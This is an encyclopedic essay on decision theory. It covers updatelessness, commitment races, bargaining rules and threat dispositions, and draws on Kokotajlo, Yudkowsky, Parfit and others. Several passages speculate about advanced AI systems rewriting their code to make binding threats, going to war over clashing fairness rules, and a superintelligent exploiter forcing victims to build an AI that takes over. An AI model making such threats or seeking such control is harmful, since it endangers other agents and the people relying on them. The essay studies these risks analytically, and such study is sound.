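An agent may be aware of every possibility and still give some of them too much weight forever. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), abramdemski imagines that Omega makes the same offer every week, always about the same coin toss. An updateless agent never stops paying the $100 a week, because its prior still gives heads a probability of one half. Some readers were happy to pay, and one pointed out that this amounts to a single mugging with repeated payments.

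In the post's second example, Lizard World, an agent's prior gives even odds to living on Earth or in a world of lizards that richly reward anyone whose policy is to update in the ordinary way. On Earth, the agent then refuses to pay Omega, even though it can see that there are no lizards. An agent needs a broad prior to learn, and a broad prior contains many such worlds. One commenter replied that an ordinary Bayesian might also give up apples for life in case a god rewards this after death. Another suggested that worlds that punish a behaviour might cancel out those that reward it. abramdemski conceded overstating the problem but doubted that everything would cancel.

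Eventual Learning, a possible remedy, keeps the agent updateless but moves its starting point forward. At time *t*, the agent chooses the policy that looks best given the beliefs it had, or would have had, at an earlier time *f*(*t*), which grows without limit. If these beliefs lag a year behind its observations, the agent pays Omega for about a year after a coin toss and then stops. If Omega tosses a new coin every week, the agent keeps paying, because the lagging beliefs never include the latest toss.

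Another remedy treats the possibilities as parties to a bargain. Suppose the agent has $500 and Omega will visit five times, each time about the same coin toss. An agent that maximises its average wealth pays every time, which leaves it with nothing on tails. If it instead maximises the product of its final wealth on heads and on tails, it pays twice and ends with $20,500 on heads or $300 on tails.

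abramdemski developed this idea in *Geometric UDT* (2025), with the example of a superintelligent machine that has to learn what people value. They value either puppies or rainbows, with equal probability. A world full of puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies, and a world full of rainbows is worth 100 if they value rainbows. The machine can easily find out which it is. If only the actual world counts, finding out and acting on the answer averages 95, so even an updateless machine does that. But suppose that people who value puppies care just as much about what the machine would have made had they valued rainbows, and the other way round. Always making rainbows then averages 100 and finding out still averages 95, so the updateless machine ignores what it learns about people's values.

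In Geometric UDT, the fallback is what an ordinary updating agent would do. The machine calculates how much each policy gains over the fallback under each hypothesis about people's values, and picks the policy with the highest product of gains. It can't choose to always make rainbows, because that would leave the puppy hypothesis with 0 instead of the 90 it gets from the fallback. One commenter noticed that two losses also have a positive product, so the rule has to exclude policies that do worse than the fallback. The rule also fails if two hypotheses value exactly opposite outcomes. Neither can gain unless the other loses, so the product is never above zero, and the machine has no reason to make improvements that would benefit all the other hypotheses.

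Soto's objection applies to all these remedies. An agent can't tell in general which updates are safe, because someone might punish it for exactly the update it has decided to allow. abramdemski answered that an agent that pays Omega some of the time gets part of the benefit of each approach. Soto accepted this for a series of decisions but not for any single one, where the agent either lets its action depend on the fact or doesn't. *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a LessWrong topic entry last edited in May 2026, describes the aim in similarly modest terms, as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence.

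### Updating on computations but not on observations

A commenter on Soto's essay proposed a simpler rule, that an agent should be updateless about what it observes but update on whatever it computes. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly, and it would still pay Omega after a coin toss. It would lose some bets about digits of pi, but the commenter expected those bets to be rare.

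Soto first objected that no sharp line separates computation from observation, a point associated with the philosopher W. V. Quine. The commenter answered that one can define an observation as whatever arrives through the agent's senses and a computation as whatever the agent calculates internally. Another reader added that an agent with unlimited computing power could still learn from observations but not from calculations. These answers give a usable definition, but under it the agent treats the same fact differently depending on how it learned that fact. For example, the agent pays if Omega tells it the digit of pi but refuses if it calculates the digit itself.

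The other objection was that even if all agents drew the line in the same place, some might still profit by ignoring what they could compute. An agent could safely give up this advantage only if it could expect the others to do so too. The commenter was willing to accept some losses and suggested that the agent could limit them by other means, such as building a second agent bound to a policy. Soto replied that the agent would have to decide on this before thinking much, so it might bind the second agent to a bad policy.

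The commenter also asked for a bargaining case in which being updateless about computations helps. The supplier's negotiator is one, since what she would learn tonight comes from reasoning about letters she already has. The same compromise also fails in Agent Simulates Predictor, where the agent learns the forecast by computing it, so the losses are not limited to bets about pi.

The losses on those bets may be smaller than they seem. *Doubts about Updatelessness* considers an agent that already knows the digit when it chooses its policy. If Omega pays out for that digit, the agent can commit to paying Omega in the opposite case, which it knows will never arise, and so collect the reward at almost no cost. If Omega asks for money for that digit, the agent refuses. This works only if Omega, when imagining the other digit, imagines an agent that still knows the true one.

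### How much should the imagined earlier self know?

Another way to keep learning is for the agent to make no early commitments and instead ask, when a situation arises, what it would have committed to beforehand if it had considered the situation with its present intelligence. A commenter described updateless decision theory this way, which would mean an agent could decide as if from an earlier point in logical time without being as foolish as it was then. But the agent's present intelligence includes a good deal of knowledge about what has happened since that earlier point, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who has written about the dangers of early commitment, asked which parts of the agent's mind the imagined earlier self should have.

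If the earlier self keeps too much of that knowledge, it already expects the threats the agent faces and decides to give in to them, so others will bully the agent. If it keeps too little, it commits the agent to things that look stupid in retrospect. Kokotajlo had heard of several ways to decide how much to keep, and recalled that each failed in some way.

Both mistakes are possible in Alice's game. If 2% of predictors are crazy, always going straight averages −0.2. But if Alice's imagined earlier self already knows that this predictor is going straight, it tells her to swerve. Normal predictors foresee this and go straight, so she gets −1 every time. Now suppose 30% are crazy, but Alice ignores everything she has learned about how common they are, and her earlier self guesses 1%. It tells her to go straight, and she averages −3 instead of the −1 she would get by swerving.

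In both cases, Alice should use what she knows about predictors in general and ignore what this one has done. This rule is easy to state when the percentages are given, but in practice she would learn how common crazy predictors are from encounters like this one, so both kinds of knowledge come from the same observations. Open-minded updatelessness has the same difficulty, since it depends on what prior the agent should have had "by their current lights".

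The commenter replied that one can picture a life as a tree that branches wherever, judging from one's prior knowledge, an observation or decision could have gone differently. The agent waits to see which branch it is on, then works out what to do there under the best plan for the whole tree. Kokotajlo's question then applies to the prior knowledge from which the tree starts. The commenter saw no drawback in theory but conceded that the calculation is too much work in practice, so real agents rely on rules of thumb drawn from experience. These put them at some disadvantage in negotiations, which the commenter thought was worth accepting to save computing effort. Kokotajlo was also wary of becoming updateless, and preferred to keep the tendencies to commit that people have inherited from their ancestors.

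## What is a commitment race, and what can it cost?

In a commitment race, each agent gains by committing before it learns of the others' commitments, so all of them commit too early. People had discussed versions of the problem since at least 2009. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes it in general terms and explains Kokotajlo's wariness about becoming updateless.

### Why agents would race

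The argument is about agents that choose actions only by their expected consequences. Such an agent doesn't care how its options came about. If someone deliberately puts it in a bad position, it makes the best of that position, just as it would if bad luck had put it there.

1. These agents make threats. One will threaten another if it expects the victim to give in and not retaliate.
2. They also give in to threats. Once a threat is credible, giving in has better consequences than resisting, unless it would invite many more threats.
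3. An agent that has bound itself can therefore get a great deal from an agent that learns of this before binding itself. In Chicken, the driver who sees the other throw out his steering wheel swerves.
4. So each agent wants to commit before it learns what the others have committed to. This includes potential victims, who can protect themselves by committing in advance never to give in.
5. An agent that commits early knows little about the world or the other agents, so it may commit to something foolish. Two agents that commit in ignorance of each other may make commitments that can't both succeed.

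In everyday life, reputation usually limits the second step. A child has reason to refuse to hand a bully his lunch money if giving in would bring the bully back tomorrow. The argument applies where the stakes are too high, or the effects of reputation too weak, for this to matter.

Kokotajlo argues that an agent is under pressure to commit before it is clever enough to foresee the disaster and choose a better commitment. He compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either to stop or to pass, and the pot grows with each pass. Suppose the pot starts at $4 and doubles each time, and whoever stops gets three quarters of it. After five passes, even the smaller share is $32. But a player who expects the other to stop next turn does better to stop now, because three quarters of the pot is more than one quarter of a pot twice the size. If there is a known last turn and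 both players reason backwards from it, the first player stops immediately, and they get $3 and $1. Agents that could all gain by thinking longer may commit early for a similar reason.

### What "first" means in a race without a clock

Each agent learns about the others in its own order, and "first" refers to that order. An agent gives in to the commitments it knows about when it chooses, regardless of when the others made them. Two agents can therefore both be first if each commits before learning anything about the other.

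Schelling (1980, first published 1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, imagined a society in which anyone can make an offer absolutely binding by adding "cross my heart". If a buyer and a seller meet in person and know each other's limits, whoever names a binding price first wins. But suppose they bargain by letter, and an offer binds its sender as soon as he signs it. The buyer signs for $16,000 on Monday, and the seller signs for $19,000 on Tuesday, before the buyer's letter arrives. Signing first doesn't help the buyer, because the seller had not yet learned of his offer. Neither can change his price, so the sale fails.

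Agents that predict each other don't have to wait for messages to learn what the others will do. If others can follow an agent's reasoning and act on it, the agent can't bluff and is under constant pressure to commit before thinking further.

Becoming updateless is a broader commitment than throwing out a steering wheel, which binds a driver in only one game. An updateless agent always does what looks best from the beliefs it had when it became updateless, so it has bound itself in every situation it might meet. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* also counts the decision to follow updateless decision theory as a commitment. That decision settles which threats the agent will make, which it will resist and which bets it will honour. If the agent believes at that point that most others give in to threats, its policy will be to make threats and carry them out. If it believes that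 some others have already bound themselves to their demands, it will accept those demands.

Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless when he first learned of the idea, and was later glad that a person can't really make such a resolution binding.

### Two fair rules that clash

Agents can come into conflict even if each commits only to resisting unfair demands. In an example from *The Commitment Races problem*, two advanced AI systems each bind themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand beyond the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as its standard. They meet many years later and go to war.

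To see how these rules can conflict, suppose two companies have to divide ten truckloads of grain, and neither gets any unless they agree. The first company earns *u*₁, which is 1 per load. The second earns *u*₂, which is 2 per load, but it can process only five loads. The efficient agreements, in which neither company can gain unless the other loses, lie on the line *u*₂ = 20 − 2*u*₁, from (5, 10) to (10, 0).

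- The Nash solution is the agreement with the largest product of the two sides' gains over having no agreement. The product *u*₁(20 − 2*u*₁) is largest when *u*₁ = 5. The companies get five loads each and earn (5, 10).
- The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get from any agreement. Each company could earn at most 10, so they must earn the same amount. Solving *u*₁ = 20 − 2*u*₁ gives about (6.67, 6.67), so the first company gets 6.67 loads and the second gets 3.33.

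The first company prefers the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, and the second prefers the Nash solution. If each commits to the rule that favours it, they demand 6.67 and 5 loads, which is more than the ten available, and both earn 0. If both had followed the same rule, whichever it was, each would have earned at least 5.

Each company could also wait and accept the other's rule if the other has committed. Suppose that if both wait, they toss a coin to choose the rule.

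| | Second commits to Nash | Second waits |
|---|---|---|
| **First commits to Kalai-Smorodinsky** | 0, 0 | 6.67, 6.67 |
| **First waits** | 5, 10 | 5.83, 8.33 |

This is a game of Chicken. The first company expects to gain by committing if it thinks there is less than a 1 in 7 chance that the second has committed. For the second company, the threshold is 1 in 5. If each is confident that the other is still undecided, both commit and lose everything. In the AI example they would lose even more, because each has also promised to punish the other.

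Both companies could sincerely think they were being fair. If the second could process all ten loads, both rules would give each company five. The five-load limit rules out only agreements that neither rule would have chosen, so the Nash solution stays the same. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves in the first company's favour because the limit lowers the most the second could earn from 20 to 10. The second can argue that losing options nobody would have chosen shouldn't reduce its share, while the first can argue that a side with less to gain should get less.

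### Economic models of incompatible commitments

In Schelling's imagined society, commitments are free and never fail. The economist Vincent Crawford published the first formal model in 1982, and in it commitments can fail. As Dutta (2011) describes the model in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, two bargainers announce their demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each privately learns what it would cost to back down, which is either nothing or more than the whole amount at stake. Each then decides whether to insist or accept the other's offer. A bargainer with the high cost always insists, and if both insist, they get nothing.

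A side that makes a large demand is betting that its own cost will turn out high and the other side's low. Crawford found that if high costs are unlikely, every equilibrium involves some risk of disagreement. Dutta proved a similar result for a slightly simpler version in which each side has a high cost with probability *q*. There is always an equilibrium in which they disagree with probability *q*², which is 9% at *q* = 0.3 and 81% at *q* = 0.9. If *q* is below 1/2, every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement.

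Public demands in politics can work this way. In 2011, the Indian activist Anna Hazare and the Indian government made incompatible demands about an anti-corruption bill, and it was unclear which side the public would take. Hazare attracted so much support that he would have lost a great deal by retreating. The government had less to lose and backed down.

*Disagreement and Authority* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2007) assumes that bargainers can bind themselves irrevocably for a small fee. Suppose two agents are dividing $100, and each can pay $1 to commit to demanding all of it. If only one commits, the other gets nothing. If neither commits, they split the money evenly. This game has three equilibria. In two of them, one agent commits and gets everything. In the third, which is symmetric, each commits 98% of the time, so they disagree about 96% of the time and average $1 each. Raising the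 fee to $10 would help them in the symmetric equilibrium, because each would then commit only 80% of the time and average $10.

In a 2008 paper, Ellingsen and Miettinen also considered commitments that sometimes fail. Suppose that each attempt succeeds 80% of the time and, for now, that there is no fee.

| | Other attempts to commit | Other doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Attempts to commit** | $18, $18 | $90, $10 |
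| **Doesn't** | $10, $90 | $50, $50 |

As long as the fee is below $8, each agent now does better by trying to commit to the full $100, whatever the other does, just as each player does better by defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If commitments never failed, an agent that was sure the other would commit would have no reason to commit too. But because they can fail, its own attempt might succeed while the other's fails, which makes trying worth the fee. Both agents therefore try to commit, and 64% of the time both succeed and get nothing.

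Dutta pointed out that in this model, whether a commitment holds depends only on luck and not on what each side demands. If insisting is a choice, an extreme demand can backfire, because the other side has less reason to back down when doing so would leave it with little. Dutta studied a version in which the cost of backing down can take any value from zero to more than the whole amount, and both sides learn the costs almost exactly before deciding whether to insist. Disagreement then disappears if both sides face the same cost, or if their costs are independent and high costs are common enough. This version better fits a politician who weighs the cost of a retreat, while Ellingsen and Miettinen's model is closer to a program that has rewritten itself never to retreat.

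The number of bargainers matters too, because a deal between two sides always requires both to agree, while a larger group can decide by majority. According to *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, which also lets commitments fail, a wasteful equilibrium always exists if everyone has to agree, but every equilibrium is efficient under majority rule.

Economic theory doesn't provide one obvious rule that everyone could commit to. The lecture slides *Behavioural Economics* show that when equally patient bargainers take turns making offers, the result approaches the Nash solution as they become more patient. Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* models bargaining in which conceding carries a penalty. As that penalty becomes very high, the model supports a different rule, the Kalai solution, which fixes the ratio between the two sides' gains.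 Two agents could therefore commit to different rules, each derived from a respectable model.

### Do people race?

*Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) reports an experiment in which pairs of people divided €12. One proposed a division, and the other could accept or reject it. If they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. In one version, both could first simultaneously and irrevocably commit to a minimum share. If both were purely selfish, the proposer would gain nothing by committing, and the responder would demand €10.

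Instead, both usually committed to about half. After some practice, pairs who could commit wasted almost none of the money, while pairs who couldn't commit still often failed to agree. Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain these results.

The players seem to have shared an idea of a fair split, though it wasn't the only candidate. If the proposer had received €7 and the responder €5, both would have gained equally compared with having no agreement. So the experiment is evidence that a shared norm can prevent a clash, but agents that have learned different norms might still clash.

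Costly threats and fights are fairly rare among people today, but Kokotajlo gives several reasons why they may be more common among advanced AI systems. These systems could bind themselves by changing their own code, and others would find such commitments easier to believe. Their victims might find it harder to retaliate, and reputation might restrain them less. Even among people, costly conflicts do happen, especially where no authority can stop them.

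The essay *Precommitments* (2026) agrees that humans can never bind themselves absolutely, because they might change their minds. Software is in principle easier to inspect than a brain, so AI systems might be able to make promises that others can check. The essay also argues that agents need to be able to bind themselves in order to cooperate. Parfit's hitchhiker, for example, survives only if the driver can believe his promise to pay for the rescue. Taking away an agent's ability to commit would therefore stop it from racing, but also from making many useful agreements.

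### Three objections

Some decision theorists think that truly rational agents wouldn't race. Readers of Kokotajlo's post also raised objections that apply to less rational agents.

One objection was that a commitment is useless unless the other side learns of it, and the other side can refuse to look. A driver in Chicken can put on a blindfold, and if both drivers do, neither gains by throwing out the steering wheel. Kokotajlo replied that putting on a blindfold is itself a kind of commitment to act on what one already believes. If both drivers blindfold themselves because each expects the other to be watching, they can still crash. A blindfold also doesn't stop the other driver from predicting what its wearer will do. The objection is strongest for agents that can observe each other only with effort or through noise, since a commitment may then fail to influence anyone.

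Another reader argued that flexibility is valuable, so an agent that really could bind itself would be very reluctant to do so. Kokotajlo agreed that each agent has to weigh the risk of committing too soon against that of committing too late. But each agent does best for itself by committing earlier than the agents would choose together, because part of what it gains by being early comes at the others' expense.

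An agent could try to keep some flexibility by making a conditional commitment, such as "I will insist on five loads unless you turn out to have a good reason to want more". But thinking of the right exceptions takes time, and in that time the agent may discover that someone will threaten it whatever it does, and then make an exception for them.

DiGiovanni's *Taboo "equilibrium"* explains why two programs might clash even if they can make any conditional commitment. Suppose Alice and Bob each choose a program to bargain for them. Bob could read Alice's program before choosing his own, but Alice can anticipate this and have hers demand more if he has looked. He could instead choose without looking and have his program lower its demand whenever there would be a clash, but Alice's program could also demand more from any program that does this. In the grain example, the first company could demand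 nine loads from a program that always gives way, leaving the second company with one. Depending on how much risk he will accept and what he believes about Alice, Bob may therefore prefer to commit blindly to a firm demand, which could clash with Alice's.

DiGiovanni also warns against attributing everything to a wish to move first. Reacting to Alice's demands may leave Bob worse off, but that doesn't mean reacting to anything else he learns about her would too. If he ignored everything to be first, he might miss an offer that would help them both.

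The third objection was that raw power matters more than bargaining position. If an agent can do at most 5 units of harm to another, its threats can't make the other give up more than 5 units. A much stronger agent can often take what it wants without bargaining, and a much weaker one can't threaten enough harm to gain much. Early commitments would then matter mainly between agents of similar strength, or where destroying things is much easier than creating them.

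This limits what threats can extract, but it doesn't remove the incentive to commit early. Kokotajlo pointed out that an ignorant agent committed to fighting anyone who refuses its plan can still get its way with a better-informed agent that cares only about consequences. But Kokotajlo conceded that one AI system on Earth might become so much more powerful than the rest that bargaining there would matter little. That system could still be in a race with distant agents that can only predict it, if it can deal with such agents at all.

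## Would rational agents refuse to race?

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to commitments. In Kokotajlo's argument, committing first gives an advantage because an agent that learns of a commitment gives in to it. Yudkowsky would instead respond to an unfair demand in a way that leaves the other side no better off for making it.

Yudkowsky's example is the ultimatum game. A proposer demands part of $10, and a responder either accepts the rest or refuses, in which case both get nothing. Suppose the responder considers $5 each fair, but the proposer has bound himself to demand $6. A responder who looks only at the consequences of her answer takes the remaining $4. Yudkowsky would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then averages slightly less than 5/6 × $6 = $5, so he would have done better to ask for $5.

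The same reasoning works for any demand of *d* dollars above 5, with 5/*d* as the limit on the probability. At that limit, the averages are:

| Proposer demands | Responder accepts | Proposer averages | Responder averages | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **$6** | 83% | $5 | $3.33 | $1.67 |
| **$7** | 71% | $5 | $2.14 | $2.86 |
| **$8** | 62.5% | $5 | $1.25 | $3.75 |
| **$9** | 56% | $5 | $0.56 | $4.44 |

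This policy loses the responder money whenever somebody makes an unfair demand. Against a demand for $6, she averages 67 cents less than if she took the $4. She gains if proposers foresee her policy and ask for $5 instead. A proposer can't get around the policy by committing earlier, because her answer depends on how much he demands, not when he committed. She refuses just often enough to make the demand unprofitable, and Yudkowsky doesn't want her to threaten the proposer in return.

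### When the two sides disagree about what is fair

An unfair demand may come from someone who sincerely thinks it is fair. Yudkowsky considered this problem earlier, in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. In his example, two agents that can read each other's code play four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both get 3 if they cooperate and 2 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Over the four rounds, each agent gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect.

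Suppose the first agent considers (12, 12) fair, while the second thinks it deserves slightly more and proposes (11, 13). If the first agent accepted, it would reward others for adopting ideas of fairness that favour themselves. But it can safely accept (10, 11). The second agent then gets less than 12, so it gains nothing from its idea of fairness, and both agents still get more than 8. Yudkowsky's rule is to accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would under a fair one. Each agent can prepare a list of increasingly unfavourable bargains of this kind, and the two can settle where their lists meet.

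Stuart Armstrong suggested a less wasteful method, in which each agent gets what the other considers its fair share. Here the agents would get (11, 12), which is better for both than (10, 11). But an agent's payoff then doesn't depend on its own claim, so it loses nothing by claiming the other deserves very little. A commenter concluded that some penalty for disagreement is necessary, at least when agents can't fully trust each other's reasoning.

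The penalty also has to be large enough to outweigh what unfair proposers gain from others. Yudkowsky pointed out that a few agents who accept bad bargains can make it profitable to demand them from everyone. Suppose 10% of responders in the ultimatum game accept anything, and the proposer can't tell who they are. The other 90% must then accept $6 demands less than about 81% of the time, instead of 83%, to keep the proposer's average payoff below $5.

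Penalties that grow with the disagreement can prevent a small clash from becoming a disaster. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; "ASI" means artificial superintelligence) gives an example in which two agents divide a pie, each committing to a share without seeing the other's commitment. If both demand 51%, each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51%. Each ends up with 47%. In general, if both demand *d*%, with *d* between 50 and two thirds of 100, each keeps (200 − 3*d*)%. If both demand 60%, each keeps only 20%, and if both demand two thirds or more, nothing is left, so the method works well only if the agents' ideas of fairness are already close.

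An agent may also refuse to join such a procedure. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, imagines a well-meaning AI system called Friendly and a hostile one called Clippy. Clippy doesn't mind a fight very much and is confident that Friendly would back down to avoid one. If Clippy agrees to a procedure that rules out the worst fights, Friendly can safely demand more, so Clippy declines. Friendly could promise not to raise its demand, but Clippy would have to verify what Friendly would have demanded without the procedure, which is hard.

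### Will the other side adapt?

Yudkowsky compares commitment races to the single-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Timeless decision theory grew out of his doubt that two perfectly rational agents who knew all about each other could do no better than defect. He finds it just as implausible that such agents would let whoever commits first in logical time take $9 of the $10, especially if this favoured the agent with less computing power.

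According to DiGiovanni, the comparison overlooks an important difference between bargaining and the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection and only need a way to reach it. In bargaining, both players prefer several possible agreements to a fight but disagree about which to choose. Even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program can insist on an uneven outcome, such as the earlier one in which one player averages 4.2 and the other 1.2.

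DiGiovanni also argues that rejecting unfair demands protects an agent only if the other side adapts to this policy. The responder doesn't adapt her policy to the proposer's, because he could exploit her if she did. He may have reasoned the same way and bound himself to a high demand before he knew anything about her. He would then make the demand even though it no longer benefits him. The commitment may still have been a good bet when he made it.

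How much this matters depends on how many proposers adapt. Suppose a share *s* of them would demand $5 from a responder who follows Yudkowsky's policy and $6 from one who gives in, while the rest demand $6 from everyone. A responder who follows the policy then gets about 5*s* + 3.33(1 − *s*) dollars on average, while one who gives in gets $4, so the policy is better if more than 40% of proposers adapt. If unfair proposers demand $9 instead of $6, the threshold falls to 10%, because giving in then yields only $1.

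Fights can raise the threshold. Suppose every refusal of a $6 demand also starts a fight that costs the responder $20 and the proposer nothing. Her policy then averages $0 against committed proposers, and it beats giving in only if more than 80% of proposers adapt. This makes agents like Clippy, which don't mind fighting, the hardest to resist.

Martín Soto replied that the proposer can use Yudkowsky's method too, by rewarding or punishing responders for their ideas of fairness. Suppose the proposer thinks he deserves $6 and can predict each responder's policy. He asks for $6 from responders who would accept this for certain, and $9 from those who would follow Yudkowsky's policy. The first group gets $4 and the second averages about 56 cents, so a responder who adapts to him will adopt his idea of fairness. The punishment costs him very little, because Yudkowsky's policy leaves him with slightly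 less than $5 on average for any unfair demand. The responder could make it cost him more by refusing large demands more often, but he could respond to that policy as well.

According to Soto, an agent has reason both to shape the other agent's incentives and to adapt to the incentives the other has created. Which reason is stronger depends on what it expects the other to do. An agent that believes most others are simulating it and will adapt to it has reason to be stubborn.

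Yudkowsky thought that highly intelligent agents would choose policies that give nobody a reason to try to outthink them, rather than compete over who can reason at the highest level. If an opponent tried to outthink him anyway, he would refuse any offer below $9, however sophisticated the opponent became. Soto agreed that agents could adopt such policies but saw no reason to think that most would. The principle that one shouldn't reward an opponent for being more sophisticated is an idea of fairness that others may not share, and if an opponent doesn't give way to an agent who follows it, both lose.

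The writer who gave the pie example noticed another difficulty. It might be wise to give in to an agent that committed itself before it knew that anyone would make an exception for such agents. The exception wouldn't encourage agents to commit themselves, because it excludes any that knew about it. But it would reward agents for committing before they understood the situation, and the race could start again. The writer called this a possibly fatal flaw in the argument that races are easy to solve.

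A commenter suggested a reason not to make such exceptions. Refusing an immovable agent punishes the earlier decision to make it immovable, even if the agent can no longer change its behaviour. If people learned that they could profit by creating immovable agents and hiding their origins, others would become suspicious of all immovable agents. This argument works only if the earlier decision-maker could in some way foresee the refusal. The writer at first thought this impossible for minds too simple to simulate the responder, but later considered that such minds might be able to imagine some of the simpler algorithms behind the responder's decision.

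### Parfit on threats

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagined a society in which nobody can deceive anyone and nobody knowingly acts against their own interests. He distinguished warnings from threats: carrying out a warning would be worse only for the other person, while carrying out a threat would be worse for both.

In this society, a person would gain by becoming a threat-fulfiller, who always carries out his threats. He could refuse to cooperate unless he got the largest share, and everyone would believe him and give in. Another person could defend herself by becoming a threat-ignorer, who never gives in to threats, even when refusing makes things worse for her. A threat-fulfiller who can see this has no reason to threaten her.

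Parfit's appendix compares what people gain from these dispositions. A person profits most from becoming a threat-fulfiller when nobody else ignores threats. Becoming a threat-ignorer is most useful when everyone else is a threat-fulfiller, but it only prevents losses. So each person could gain by adopting both dispositions, whatever the others do, yet everyone could be worse off if all did so, because threats would be useless but someone might still foolishly make one. Parfit noted that this reasoning fails if one person's change would cause everyone else to change too, which he thought unlikely in a large society.

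In Parfit's example of that risk, two people are on a desert island. One, a threat-fulfiller, has a bomb that could destroy the island and has enslaved the other by threatening to set it off. The victim makes himself a threat-ignorer, which ends his slavery. Then the first man briefly forgets this and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The victim refuses, and both die.

According to Parfit, it was rational for the victim to become a threat-ignorer, because the expected benefit was enormous and the risk small. But refusing to hand over the coconut was irrational, because the victim knew it would kill him and help nobody. Parfit called such a person "rationally irrational". In general, it can be rational to acquire a disposition even if some of the acts it leads to are irrational.

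The philosopher David Gauthier disagreed. His *Assure and Threaten* (1994) describes two neighbours who would both benefit from helping each other harvest. One neighbour's crops ripen first, and he plans to sell his farm and retire to Florida after the harvest. If he always does whatever is best for him from that moment on, he won't return the other's help. The other neighbour foresees this, so both harvest alone. Gauthier concluded that an agent shouldn't judge each act only by its consequences from then on. Returning the help can be rational because it is part of the best overall course of action the agent could have chosen.

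Parfit returned to the dispute in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001). By then, Gauthier had conceded that an agent need not stick to a disposition that has made its life worse. Parfit changed the example so that ignoring threats had once saved the victim's life, and a rescue party had just landed on the beach. The disposition had been worth having overall, but Parfit thought it would still be absurd for the victim to die for a coconut when he could soon be free.

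The same question arises for a responder who refuses $4. Parfit could agree that she should make herself someone who refuses, if proposers will see this and demand less. But suppose she hasn't done so and will meet only one proposer, who has already bound himself to demand $6. Parfit's view implies that she should take the $4, whereas Yudkowsky would still sometimes refuse. In a race, this difference matters most for agents that didn't bind themselves in time.

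### From one game to a decision theory

Wei Dai was less confident than Yudkowsky that the problem has a good solution, even in theory. Dai had worked on it intermittently since 2009 without much progress, and others seemed to have got stuck in the same place. Yudkowsky had explained what to do in one game, but Dai didn't know how to turn this into a decision theory, even one as informal as the original description of UDT2. Dai thought the best approach might be to try to win races as cleverly as possible, or some messy mixture of racing and cooperating.

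Yudkowsky conceded that there is "some basic structural issue here which I don't know how to resolve". He used the ultimatum example to show what properties a solution should have and to rule out naive proposals, and did not claim to have derived it from first principles.

*Cooperative Oracles* attempts a more general theory by developing Yudkowsky's earlier proposal mathematically. It gives each player a utility function and a "fair set", the outcomes in which the player doesn't feel exploited. But it assumes the fair sets from the start, just as Yudkowsky's proposal assumed a "magical" definition of the fair outcome. Neither explains how agents that start with different ideas of fairness would come to agree.

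### Agents with defences against exploitation

Kokotajlo agreed with much of Yudkowsky's answer. A responder who turns down $4 doesn't look only at consequences, so the original argument doesn't apply to her. Kokotajlo expected truly rational agents to handle races well but wasn't confident that the AI systems people build would. Developers might deliberately build systems that follow standard decision theory, or a system might pick up such habits early, before it could think of anything better.

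Kokotajlo later became more optimistic, partly because bullies do worse if enough potential victims resist. Suppose a proposer demands $9, and some responders always refuse while the rest give in. He earns more than he would by asking everyone for $5 if fewer than 44% refuse. If each refusal also starts a fight that costs him $5, that threshold drops to 29%. Few agents start out caring only about consequences unless somebody designs them that way, and evolution or experience may already have given many agents defences against bullying.

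Kokotajlo also came to doubt that any simple decision theory would do well among many different agents that can learn about each other and make binding commitments. Most humans might do better than the best simple theory. A more practical agent might combine ordinary reasoning about consequences with a rule against choosing any option that would clearly let others exploit it.

The rule works only as well as the agent can recognise exploitation. A powerful opponent could simulate the agent many times to find an offer that takes advantage of the agent without breaking the rule. Kokotajlo suggested that the agent could count any offer found this way as exploitation. The opponent would then succeed only if the agent didn't know about the simulations. The rule might also be so cautious that the agent turns down good offers.

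DiGiovanni objected that others might adopt equally rigid rules against compromising. Kokotajlo replied that an agent that never gives in to threats can't be exploited through them, because exploitation has to benefit the exploiter. But he accepted that other agents might still harm it because of commitments they had already made, and that if there were enough such agents, resisting might do it more harm than good. DiGiovanni expected such commitments to be rare, since most agents would have too much to lose.

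Dai was more worried about AI systems that learn from people or defer to them, because people often give in to threats and governments negotiate with terrorists. Kokotajlo answered that most people would pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is uncommon because governments suppress it. Dai thought exploitation could be much worse among advanced AI systems than among people. Human exploiters have to keep their victims alive and prevent rebellions, whereas a superintelligent exploiter could demand that its victims build an AI system with the exploiter's goals and let it take over.

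Kokotajlo agreed that systems that defer to people would be about as good at this as the people they defer to. Systems that learn from people could in principle become better. If AI led to terrible conflicts, Kokotajlo thought human-like incompetence would be one of the most likely causes, along with systems built to care only about consequences. Future threats may also be so unlike past ones that people handle them worse than they handle threats today. Kokotajlo still thought it most likely that AI systems would argue, occasionally fight and eventually establish a stable society, but considered the risk serious enough to make the problem a top priority.

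### Would they agree on what is fair in time?

If all capable agents came to share one idea of fairness before they committed themselves, unfair demands would be rare and agents following Yudkowsky's policy would lose almost nothing by it. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently intelligent agents to reach policies that work well together. Soto thinks this depends too much on the agents' early beliefs.

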